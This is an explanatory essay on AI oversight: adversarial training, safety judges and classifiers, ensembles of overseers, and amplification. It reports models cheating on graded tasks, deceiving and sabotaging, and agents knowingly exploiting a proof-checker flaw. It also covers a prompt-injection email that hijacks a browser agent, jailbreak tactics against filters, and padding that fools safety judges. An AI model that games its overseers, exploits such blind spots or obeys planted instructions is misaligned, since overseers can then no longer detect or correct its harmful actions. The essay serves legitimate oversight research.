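An overseer can miss more violations when it has more information. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which a related model, GPT-6 Astra, had broken the rules. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). OpenAI's report on the test doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records. The result shows a weakness that training could exploit, but nobody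 had trained GPT-6 Astra against this overseer.

### Chance, generalisation or strategy

A learner might reach a blind spot by chance, when it produces something the overseer wrongly approves and training makes such outputs more common. It might also learn to exploit one error and carry the habit over to new situations. Or it might work out what its overseer will approve and aim for that.

The evidence for chance discovery is the strongest. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n selection lowered the gold score without changing the model. Zhang sampled the models before training and checked for eleven persistent kinds of error. Among programs that passed the weak tests, nine of the eleven were already at least as common as after training. In Google's run, the model silently took some shortcuts from the beginning. More generally, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most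 safety-relevant properties of Gemini seem to come from pretraining and *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates example answers, rather than from reinforcement learning. Developers can therefore find some blind spots by sampling the model before they train it, if the failures are common enough to turn up.

Models can also generalise from cheating to other misbehaviour, though how far varies. In an Anthropic experiment described in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a model hints about cheating and trained it on programming tasks. It learned to cheat, but also began to deceive and sabotage, which nobody had trained it to do. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed greatly reduced this other misbehaviour, so what it learned depended on more than which outputs earned reward. An open-model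 replication, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found consistent cheating but wider misbehaviour on only some of the tests.

In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. As the essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts, it cheated on many kinds of graded tasks but, like the ordinary version, refused to help with a terrorist plot. It stopped refusing when the researchers told it that it would be graded and showed it a grader. A habit of cheating when graded could lead a learner into a blind spot it never encountered in training, and sampling the untrained model would not reveal the risk.

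There is less evidence that strategy explains what happens in training, although current models can clearly recognise a flaw and exploit it. Google DeepMind set 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents to work on 71 mathematics problems and told them not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the proof checker, and others learned of it. According to Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026), 9% of the agents used the flaw deliberately, another 5% used it after some hesitation, 24% refused, and 62% never noticed it. These agents were not in training, so the experiment shows that some were able and willing to exploit a flaw, but not how that ability or willingness arose.

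Either strategy or a learned association between graders and cheating could make Qi and colleagues' model sensitive to a visible grader. To hide shortcuts on purpose, a model would also need control over its written reasoning, which many models lack. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning only 0.3% of the time at lengths of 10,000 characters, and that reinforcement learning reduced such control more than tenfold in the models studied. These findings make deliberate concealment less likely in those models, but they apply less to Google's, because Gemini models have more control than OpenAI's, according to Cheng.

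A clearer test would give the learner a written description of its overseer that reveals a blind spot, then check whether the learner exploits it without having been rewarded for anything similar. None of the training experiments above did this. In each, the learner could have reached the blind spot through trial and error or from a habit picked up on other tasks.

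## What happened when adversarial training was tried on catastrophe avoidance?

In the earliest experiment close to Christiano's scheme, *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted a program to learn three Atari games without causing a single catastrophe. For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the learner proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher blocked it, a safe action took its place, and the learner received a penalty. The team then trained an image classifier, called the blocker, to copy the researcher's decisions. The blocker took over for the next 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

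Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so Saunders and colleagues chose one outcome in each game to forbid as a catastrophe. Without oversight, the learner caused more than ten thousand of these catastrophes in every game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
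| Road Runner | The player loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

In Pong, the overseer had to label only about 20,000 frames, at 0.8 seconds each, of which 120 were attempted catastrophes. The blocker trained on these labels even stopped a learner that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. But Pong was an easy case, because the player can avert each catastrophe at the last moment and the overseer needs no skill at the game.

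Saunders and colleagues also tried penalizing the learner without a blocker, and it never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, once the learner rarely entered the zone, further training made it forget what it had learned about the zone, and the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 30%. When the researchers ended the training and made the learner always take its most probable action, it stopped attempting catastrophes. The labels were good enough to produce a perfect blocker, so the failure was in the learner. Because further training can cause such forgetting, a search in the hardening loop that finds nothing applies only to the learner as it was during the search, and the guarantee lapses if training continues.

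### A blocker with a weak spot

Road Runner posed a further difficulty because the learner could gain by dying. A death at the right moment sends the player back to repeat part of Level 1, where points are easier to earn than on Level 2. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker apparently didn't detect the danger in that position, and the death rate rose almost as high as it was without oversight.

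The learner knew nothing about the blocker, but Saunders and colleagues describe its exploration as a random search for inputs that fool the blocker, with each success rewarded by a higher score. They conclude that a model standing in for a human overseer has to withstand a learner whose behaviour shifts towards the model's mistakes. One remedy they suggest is to bring the human back for more rounds of labelling as the learner's behaviour changes.

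Mistakes in the human labels caused some of the deaths. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker, and deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. They found some of the mistakes by looking for frames where the blocker disagreed with its training label. This method can catch lapses of attention, but the blocker would probably have learned any mistake the overseer made consistently, and so would agree with the wrong label. The improved rate still amounts to about 1,600 deaths over 16 million frames.

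The method also takes more human labelling time as the learner improves. Once the Pong learner had mostly learned to avoid the zone, only about one frame in 100,000 showed an attempted catastrophe. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days of human labelling. Saunders and colleagues therefore recommended searching for catastrophes deliberately, as the adversary does in Christiano's scheme.

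### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took up a project that Christiano had proposed and used people as the adversaries. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a language model that reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. A fourth sentence that introduced a new injury counted as a catastrophe. The learner was a classifier that read each proposed sentence and blocked it if the estimated probability of a new injury was too high. The language model then wrote another sentence.

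Contractors were the overseers. Injury meant anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death, on the most natural reading of the text. They could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and "unsure" counted as "yes" in training. Before starting, each contractor had to match the staff's labels on ten snippets, and the staff audited some of their later work. Most training snippets (89%) got only one label. When labels conflicted, a staff member's label took priority, then the most common one, and ties went to the more injurious answer. For the test data, two people labelled every snippet and a more trusted auditor settled their disagreements.

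The two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary snippets and 10.2% of adversarial ones, so the labels were least reliable on the cases the adversary sought out. Even 0.39% is large given how rare injuries were. Only 2.4% of ordinary snippets contained one, so there were 391 disagreements for 2,447 injuries. The disagreement rates also exclude any injuries that both labellers overlooked.

Redwood used three kinds of attack in turn:

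- Contractors wrote snippets by hand and watched the classifier's score as they edited.
- GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased successful attacks, and people checked the paraphrases that got past the classifier.
- Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

In the first and third attacks, contractors could submit a snippet only if the classifier gave it less than a 5% probability of describing an injury and they believed it did describe one. Other people then labelled the submissions, and in the training data they found an injury in only 46% of the handwritten snippets and 62% of the rewrites. If Redwood had relied on the contractors' judgment, about half of the handwritten snippets would have been wrongly labelled as injuries in the training data.

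### Did adversarial training make the classifier safer?

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. In a test of 100,033 new snippets, the classifier passed two of the 2,447 injurious snippets before the training and two after it. Redwood estimated that about 3.0 in 100,000 filtered sentences would contain an injury before the training and 2.2 after it, with margins of error much larger than the difference.

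Most of this reliability came from a strict threshold. The final classifier blocked any sentence with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%. Redwood chose the lowest threshold at which readers still liked the filtered sentences about as much as unfiltered ones. The classifier flagged about a quarter of harmless snippets, but these false alarms did little harm because the language model could write another sentence, whereas a self-driving car in traffic can't keep proposing new manoeuvres until its overseer approves one.

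Adversarial training did make failures harder to find on purpose.

| Average time to find a failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

A doubling is far from the exhaustive search that the theory requires, and labels, adversary and learner all contributed to the shortfall.

Problems with the labels made it hard to count the remaining failures. Together, Redwood's four versions of the classifier missed four different snippets in the ordinary test. When the researchers reread them, they judged one clearly injurious and the other three, including both of the final classifier's misses, open to interpretation. Because of a miscommunication with the labelling company, the test labels also lacked the "unsure" option, so many borderline attacks counted as full failures. These problems make the classifier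 look worse than it was, but any injuries that both the labellers and the classifier missed would make it look better.

The contractors were weak adversaries. They mostly submitted indirect or ambiguous injuries, and many reused a few simple tactics. In about an hour with the same tool, one researcher got the classifier to accept a passage in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly. Redwood had updated the classifier only once while collecting the rewrites, so the contractors had little reason to look for new tactics. The 26-minute figure therefore measures how well the classifier resists those contractors, and a better adversary might find worse failures.

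The classifier had 304 million parameters, which was small even for 2022. In a follow-up, Redwood replaced the strict threshold with an ordinary cut-off of 50%. The classifier then classified more than 99% of held-out rewrites as harmless, although it had trained on thousands of similar ones. It had not learned to detect the injuries in these rewrites, whatever the quality of the labels.

Redwood later decided that its first announcement had been too positive in tone and added a notice saying so. The project had aimed for a system that never produced an injury, as far as anyone could tell. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". But the team didn't regard the project as proof that the method fails, because better training choices might have changed the outcome. They also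 wanted future tasks in which only a capable system can cause a catastrophe. A classifier that misreads a sentence fails through incompetence, which a larger model might fix without teaching anyone much about alignment.

### When a model does the labelling

Developers now run searches that produce far more examples than people could label. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a search for attacks on an agent that operates a web browser. An attacking model, trained by reinforcement learning, writes instructions to hide in emails and web pages. A simulator shows it how the agent would react, including the agent's private reasoning, and the attacker revises its text before finalizing it. OpenAI then trains the agent on attacks that work. In one case, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send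 the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

A program can check whether a browser agent sent a resignation letter, or whether a PIN leaked in OpenAI's later GPT-Red system. Other attacks on browser agents are harder to judge, and OpenAI doesn't give an error rate for how it decides whether an attack succeeded.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced filters that guard a language model against requests for help with dangerous things such as chemical or biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version. Both versions learn from synthetic examples based on written rules. People then try to get the guarded model to answer eight forbidden questions, and language models grade the answers. The graders write a list of criteria for each question, and an answer counts as harmful if it meets at least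 half as many as an unguarded model's answer does. An attack that succeeds on more than five of the eight questions counts as a high-risk vulnerability.

The older system had one filter that read only the question and another that read only the answer. Attackers could have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent by itself. The new filter reads the answer together with the question. Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one, which is about half the rate. With so few vulnerabilities found, this is weak evidence that the new system is more robust. If the two systems were equally robust and each discovery were independent, the new one would do at least this well about 25% of the time.

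The result again depended on who was attacking. Cunningham and colleagues next built a cheaper two-stage system, and in 569,000 queries no participant found an attack that got all eight answers in full detail. Experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, did find universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on most questions in a field.

The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for the first generation, so false alarms can't exceed 0.05% of that traffic. Harm that both the filters and the graders overlook isn't included in the flag rate or the vulnerability count, so neither gives an upper limit on misses.

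### How accurate are the judges?

Tests of language models as safety judges give some idea of how large such errors can be. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four widely used judges on 50 harmful and 50 safe answers, labelled by majority vote of three people. They then had another model rewrite the answers as stories. In a separate test, they added harmless text before and after each original answer.

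| Judge | False alarms | Misses | Misses on stories | Misses with harmless text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 22% | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 12% | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% | 100% |

People gave the stories the same labels as the originals, despite the change of style. WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original answers and the least accurate once they were surrounded by harmless text. Someone who chose a judge by its ordinary accuracy would therefore have picked the one that padding fooled most, and a learner trained against it would only need to pad its answers. The sample is also small. WildGuard's 2% miss rate is one miss in 50, so the true rate could be as high as about 9%.

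Redwood's strict threshold would not work with every judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that a judge called JailJudge, tested on responses from Llama-3.1-8B, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. Guessing gives 0.5, so a stricter threshold would have flagged safe and harmful responses at almost the same rate. Like the paper's other results, these figures cover only responses that another judge had already flagged. The paper also cites a peer-reviewed ICLR 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that safety judges tend to be overconfident and that their confidence is less reliable under attack and on responses from unfamiliar models.

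Describing exactly what counts as a catastrophe may not be enough to correct a judge. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) changed the definition of "unsafe" in the instructions to 13 judges, which mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training. They made better use of facts they had been missing. On 194 English prompts that mention slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation raised the average F1 score, a measure that combines misses and false alarms, by 0.06, or about 10%. An explanation can therefore help a judge that doesn't know a new word for a drug, but it is less likely to help one that learned to classify different requests as dangerous than the developers would. Such a judge makes systematic errors.

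### How many labelled cases would be enough?

Suppose the developers want to show that an overseer's miss rate is below one in a million. They draw n cases at random, obtain correct labels for all of them, and find no misses. If the true miss rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, which requires

n ≥ ln 20 / p, or about 3/p.

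With p at one in a million, that comes to about three million cases. One miss in the sample raises the requirement to about 4.7 million, and two raise it to 6.3 million. By the same rule, finding no misses among the 50 harmful answers in Eiras and colleagues' test would show only that the miss rate is below about 6%.

Whether the three million cases must be outputs or catastrophes depends on how the miss rate is defined. If it is the share of all outputs that are missed catastrophes, three million outputs are enough. If it is the share of catastrophes that the overseer misses, the developers need three million catastrophes. In Redwood's ordinary stories, 2.4% of snippets contained an injury, so finding three million injuries would mean labelling about 120 million snippets. Redwood estimated that labelling 30,000 snippets cost about $10,000, so this would cost about $40 million.

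The calculation also assumes that the reference labels are right. If labellers disagreed as often as Redwood's did, three million ordinary snippets would produce nearly 12,000 disputes, and a single confirmed miss would be enough to fail the test. If the reference labellers made the same mistake as the overseer, it would count as a correct answer.

Even with perfect labels, the result applies only to cases from the same source as the sample. Redwood's final classifier let an injury through about once in 45,000 ordinary sentences, yet a contractor with the rewriting tool could find a failure in 26 minutes. In Road Runner, the learner took 16 million frames to discover the top right-hand corner. A sample of three million earlier frames would probably have contained few or no deaths there, so it would have shown little about the blocker's worst failure. The developers could draw a new sample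 after training, but they would need another three million cases each time further training changed the learner's behaviour. None of these samples would cover inputs that an attacker picks after the learner's release.

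## Do several overseers make fewer dangerous mistakes than one?

Rereading doesn't help an analyst with a blind spot, but a second analyst might. Suppose three overseers each miss 1% of catastrophes and wrongly flag 1% of safe drives. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that one overseer's miss tells us nothing about whether the others will miss the same drive. If the majority decides, a catastrophe gets through when at least two of the three miss it, which has a probability of

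3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

Majority voting also cuts false alarms to 0.03%. If instead any one overseer can veto a drive, a catastrophe gets through only when all three miss it, which happens one time in a million. But the panel then flags 2.97% of safe drives, about three times as many as one overseer would.

A panel can correct systematic errors if its members err on different cases. The analyst in the earlier example treats any street 6.5 metres or wider as a main road, when the right threshold is seven metres. Suppose a second analyst sets the threshold at 6.8 metres and a third sets it correctly. If each analyst has a veto, the third catches all the speeding. Under majority voting, the first two outvote the third on streets between 6.8 and 7 metres wide, and the car learns to speed there.

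A veto can also leave the learner with no safe policy. If one overseer flags driving on in the fog and another flags stopping, together they flag every policy, although either alone would leave the car an option.

Equal votes are not always best, even when errors are independent. In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2018) analyse a rule that weights each expert's vote by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the expert is right. This rule makes the fewest errors overall if the experts are independent and the two possible answers are equally likely. An expert who is right 99% of the time gets a weight of 4.6, and one who is right 90% of the time gets 2.2, so one 99% expert outvotes two 90% experts. With equal votes, those three would be wrong 1.2% of the time, compared with 1% for the best expert alone. Berend and Kontorovich proved that the error falls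 exponentially as good experts join, but they call independence the one truly restrictive assumption.

### When the overseers share a blind spot

Suppose that half of each overseer's misses, or 0.5% of all catastrophes, are cases that every overseer misses. The other half remain independent.

| Panel | Misses if all errors are independent | Misses if half are common to all |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 1% | 1% |
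| Majority of three | 0.03% | 0.51% |
| Veto by any of three | 0.0001% | 0.50% |
| Veto by any of 100 | Practically none | 0.50% |

With the shared blind spot, the three-way veto misses 5,000 times as many catastrophes as the independent calculation predicts, and more overseers don't help.

The difference matters most after training, when selection pressure can multiply the original miss rate, m, by up to K. If the overseers' errors are independent, the three-way veto makes m 10,000 times smaller, so developers can apply about 13 more bits of selection pressure without raising the bound on the risk. With the shared blind spot, the veto only halves m, which allows one more bit.

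### Christiano's reliability amplification

Christiano wanted to build a strong overseer by combining many calls to a weaker agent to answer a question. If each call fails badly 1% of the time, and one such failure can spoil the result, a combination of ten calls fails badly about 10% of the time. Repeating the process several times would make failure almost certain. In 2016 Christiano therefore proposed a companion step, *reliability amplification*, which combines several unreliable agents into a more reliable one.

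The proposal treats each agent as a random draw. With probability 1 − ε the agent is benign, and with probability ε it is an adversary. For a single decision, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw three agents.
2. Let them discuss the decision, after which each proposes an action.
3. Have each agent vote for every proposal it approves of.
4. Pick at random among the proposals with the most votes.

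The probability that two or more of the agents are bad is about 3ε², and the procedure can't help in that case. The probability that exactly one is bad is about 3ε. If the group then picked a proposal at random, it would choose the bad one a third of the time, and the failure rate would still be ε. The benefit therefore depends on how much better than chance the two benign agents are at recognising a good proposal. If they always succeed, the failure rate falls from ε to about 3ε², for example from 1% to 0.03%.

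Christiano thought the failure rate would fall to the order of ε² at best, and more likely by a constant factor. For example, if a lone bad agent still controls the outcome 10% of the time, one round reduces a 1% failure rate to about 0.33%. Five nested rounds would reduce it to about 0.003%, but they would need 243 agents, and the 10% figure would have to hold in every round.

Engineers protect computers from faults by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. That works because all the correct runs give the same answer, whereas a decision can have many good answers. Christiano gives the example of agents that choose at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with different good answers can't agree on one, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and no voting scheme can get the failure rate below 1%.

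A long task adds another difficulty. Suppose three agents are investigating whether a bridge design is safe, each with its own plan. If they vote on the first step, the winning step makes sense only as part of its author's plan. The other two can't continue that plan if its author fails later, so the group depends on a single agent. The agents could avoid this by developing a common plan that any of them could carry on. It would also be enough for any two of them to share a plan, if the third could settle their later disputes.

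The agents must also have roughly equal abilities. Christiano imagines a draw that usually produces a friendly human but occasionally a malicious superintelligence. Two humans who discussed a decision with a superintelligence would probably do what it wanted. Even if they rejected its proposal, it could tip the vote towards whichever of theirs had a flaw too subtle for them to notice. The probability that at least one of the three agents is bad is about 3ε, compared with ε for a single agent, so in this situation the procedure could raise the risk.

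Discussion also takes time away from thinking about the decision, so each round of reliability amplification reduces ability somewhat. If combining agents to gain ability makes failure ten times as likely, and each round of reliability amplification cuts that likelihood to a third, it takes just over two rounds to return to the original failure rate. The scheme makes progress only if combining agents adds more ability than those rounds remove. Christiano considered it quite plausible, but not certain, that it would.

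One reader objected that the scheme assumes a small chance of failure on every input. If each copy is more likely than not to fail on some question, a majority vote is even more likely to fail. With three copies, a 60% failure rate for each becomes 65% for the majority, and 90% becomes 97%. Christiano replied that the proposal's definition requires a benign agent to be benign on all inputs. The number ε is the chance that the whole agent has gone bad, and a separate proposal, *security amplification*, deals with agents that fail on particular inputs. The reader also asked where failures that don't depend on the input would come from.

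That question is hard to answer for today's language models. Copies of one model have the same weights, so if training produced a bad model, every copy is bad. The draw that the proposal relies on happened only once, during training. Another reader similarly noted that a vote among three identical agents achieves nothing. Developers would need separately trained models, and the benefit would depend on how much their errors overlap.

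### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers first measured this overlap in reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) replaced a single reward model with several. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the two cautious scoring rules used in that study. One lowers an answer's score when the reward models disagree about it, and the other uses the lowest score any model gives, much like a veto. Coste and colleagues argued that ensembles were an effective defence against overoptimization, but their preference labels were synthetic.

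Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained five language models in each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then turned each one into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on ordinary data. But when two with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

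This disagreement made ensembles useful. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, summaries selected by a single reward model scored higher than the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble of five reward models that shared their pretraining and 90% for five pretrained separately. Selecting by an ensemble's lowest score was generally worse than selecting by its average.

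The ensembles did not prevent every kind of reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against the ensemble with separate pretraining, the share of its answers in list format rose from the 8% typical of the human data to about 50%. Summaries became twice as long and copied more of the original text. In a different task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so neither averaging their scores nor letting any one of them veto an answer could have stopped them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong way once training had moved the outputs far from the human examples.

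### How often do language models fail together?

Models from different companies could be more independent than five models trained on one company's data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Data | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
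|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

When a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, though the two have no publicly known connection. More accurate models tended to agree more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies and similar designs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models agreed on their errors 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

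Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong options or faulty questions, but it is a problem for oversight either way, because an overseer that believes the same falsehood as the learner will approve the learner's wrong answer. An overseer therefore has to be independent of the learner as well as of the other overseers.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges favor models similar to themselves, using nine judges and 39 models. Their measure of similarity is zero for two models that agree only as often as their accuracy predicts, and it rises as their mistakes become more alike. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, including models from other companies, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct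 and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. They also found that the mistakes of leading models became more alike as the models improved.

An overseer who only passes or flags has just one way to be wrong about a transcript, so the important question is how often several overseers are wrong on the same one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with judges from seven companies. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of k judges is worth about

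k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes.

Kohli found a φ of 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

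Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so some of these errors may be matters of interpretation. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the result. The panel was worth only 2.7 votes on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a different test with fixed correct answers.

### Why correlations and disagreement can miss the blind spot

A low correlation between the misses of each pair of overseers is not enough to make a veto safe. Suppose three overseers each miss ten of 1,000 catastrophes, and each pair has exactly one miss in common. If the shared misses are three different catastrophes, one for each pair, a veto catches everything. If they are all the same catastrophe, it gets past all three overseers. The individual miss rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

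Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that such pairwise data cannot determine how often three or more models all fail on the same problem. Chen then measured this rate directly for 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted 2.1%. The gap grew as more models joined the pool, as it would if some problems were too hard for every model. With only 17 shared failures, the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

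The question format also mattered. Of 79 graduate-level science questions, ten stumped every model when the models had to write their own answers, but almost none did when the questions were multiple-choice. In a large pool, one model may pick the right option by luck, which hides a gap in knowledge that all the models share. Lucky guesses don't help a panel with a veto, because an overseer who guesses will also flag many safe drives.

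Developers might hope to find the blind spot by looking for transcripts on which the overseers disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why this fails for overseers who give scores. Suppose each overseer's error on an answer is c + u, where c is common to all and u is the overseer's own. With J overseers, the variance of the error in their average score is

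Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Adding overseers shrinks the second term but not the first. Disagreement between overseers depends only on u, because c moves every score by the same amount. If every overseer overrates an answer by 0.2, the scores are the same as if the answer were 0.2 better. The developers need evidence other than the scores to tell these two cases apart.

Searching for high scores then exploits c. For n candidates and an average score whose error has variance v, Afrin and Shihab show that the panel overrates the selected answer by at most √(2v ln n) on average. This bound leaves out any constant error on the question and assumes that very large errors are rare. If half of each overseer's error variance is common to all overseers, even an unlimited panel only halves v. The bound for that panel with 10,000 candidates is then the same as for a single overseer with 100 candidates.

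In a small experiment, Afrin and Shihab had five judges select among 32 attempts by a weak model at each of 120 arithmetic problems. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct attempt. Ranking attempts by the judges' average score led to a correct choice on 10.0% of the problems, compared with 10.8% when ranking by the lowest score any judge gave and 7.5% when using the best single judge. These differences are too small to show that one rule is better. But the panel beat the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points, and its scores were less inflated.

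### What makes errors less alike?

The following table shows how well various measures have worked.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewording the instructions, reordering the labels, or making answers more random | No real change (Kohli) |
| Asking judges to reason step by step | Nine judges worth 1.9 votes instead of 2.2 (Kohli) |
| Keeping only the best judge from each company | Seven judges worth 1.9 votes (Kohli) |
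| Weighting votes by accuracy or estimated error patterns | Closes at most 11% of the gap to independent voting (Kohli) |
| Pretraining reward models separately | Preferred 90% of the time instead of 87.3% (Eisenstein and colleagues) |
| Using different models instead of repeated samples from one | Error correlation of 0.42 instead of 0.80 (Chen) |

Choosing judges from different companies helps only a little. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same company and 0.39 for judges from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by only two to seven percentage points.

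Using different models instead of repeated samples from one model made a larger difference to the correlation, but improved accuracy only modestly. When Chen compared three models of similar ability with three samples from the best of them, the mixed group was on average 2.7 points more accurate. On mathematics the advantage was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance. Mixing models of different ability reduced accuracy. Across all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote on the harder test was on average ten points less accurate than the group's best member. Weaker models can be less correlated with strong ones simply because they make additional mistakes.

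People's judgments seem to be more independent of one another than language models' are. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models' labels were worth. But the reference answer was the majority view of such people, so a misconception most of them shared would have counted as correct.

A different kind of check, such as a speed log or a program that tests an answer exactly, is more likely to fail in different places. Afrin and Shihab recommend combining an exact checker with a separate judge to estimate a panel's shared errors. When they tried this on arithmetic problems, 80 pairs of answers were far too few to give a useful bound, and they calculated that they would need about 100,000.

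None of these experiments measured a miss rate as low as one in a million, and developers can't establish one by multiplying the miss rates of individual overseers. If they tested each of three overseers on about 300 catastrophes and found no misses, they could say with 95% confidence that each one misses less than 1%. Multiplying the three rates gives one in a million only if the overseers' errors are independent. Without that assumption, developers would have to test the whole panel on about three million catastrophes, as many as they would need for a single overseer.

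## Can amplification produce an overseer that the learner cannot fool?

Every member of a panel judges the same transcript, so a catastrophe that is too subtle for each of them also gets past the panel. *Amplification* uses the extra overseers differently, by dividing a question that is too hard for any of them into parts that each can answer. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), proposed training AI systems on hard tasks in this way. Suppose the analyst has to judge a manoeuvre that is too complicated to assess alone. The procedure is as follows:

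1. The analyst splits the question into smaller ones, such as how fast the car was going and whether it could have stopped in time.
2. Copies of an AI model answer the smaller questions, and the analyst combines their answers.
3. The developers train a new model to give the combined answer directly, a step known as *distillation*.
4. The new model replaces the old one in step 2, and the analyst moves on to harder questions.

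At each stage, the overseer is the analyst with many calls to the current model, whereas the learner is a single model. This is meant to keep the overseer ahead however capable the learner becomes. But the procedure guarantees only that the overseer is at least as capable as it takes to produce the answers the new model learns to imitate, and the new model may be more capable than that.

### Knowing what the learner knows

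Even a capable overseer can fail at *informed oversight*, the problem of finding out everything the learner knows about how good its action is. Christiano's early example was an AI that makes art and may have plagiarised it. The AI could know which obscure picture it copied, but the overseer might have to search through every picture ever made to find it.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a more dangerous version. Developers train a model to predict what cameras will show, then search for actions that lead to good-looking predictions. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. An overseer who sees only the predicted footage would approve them, even though the model that predicted it has the information that the footage is false.

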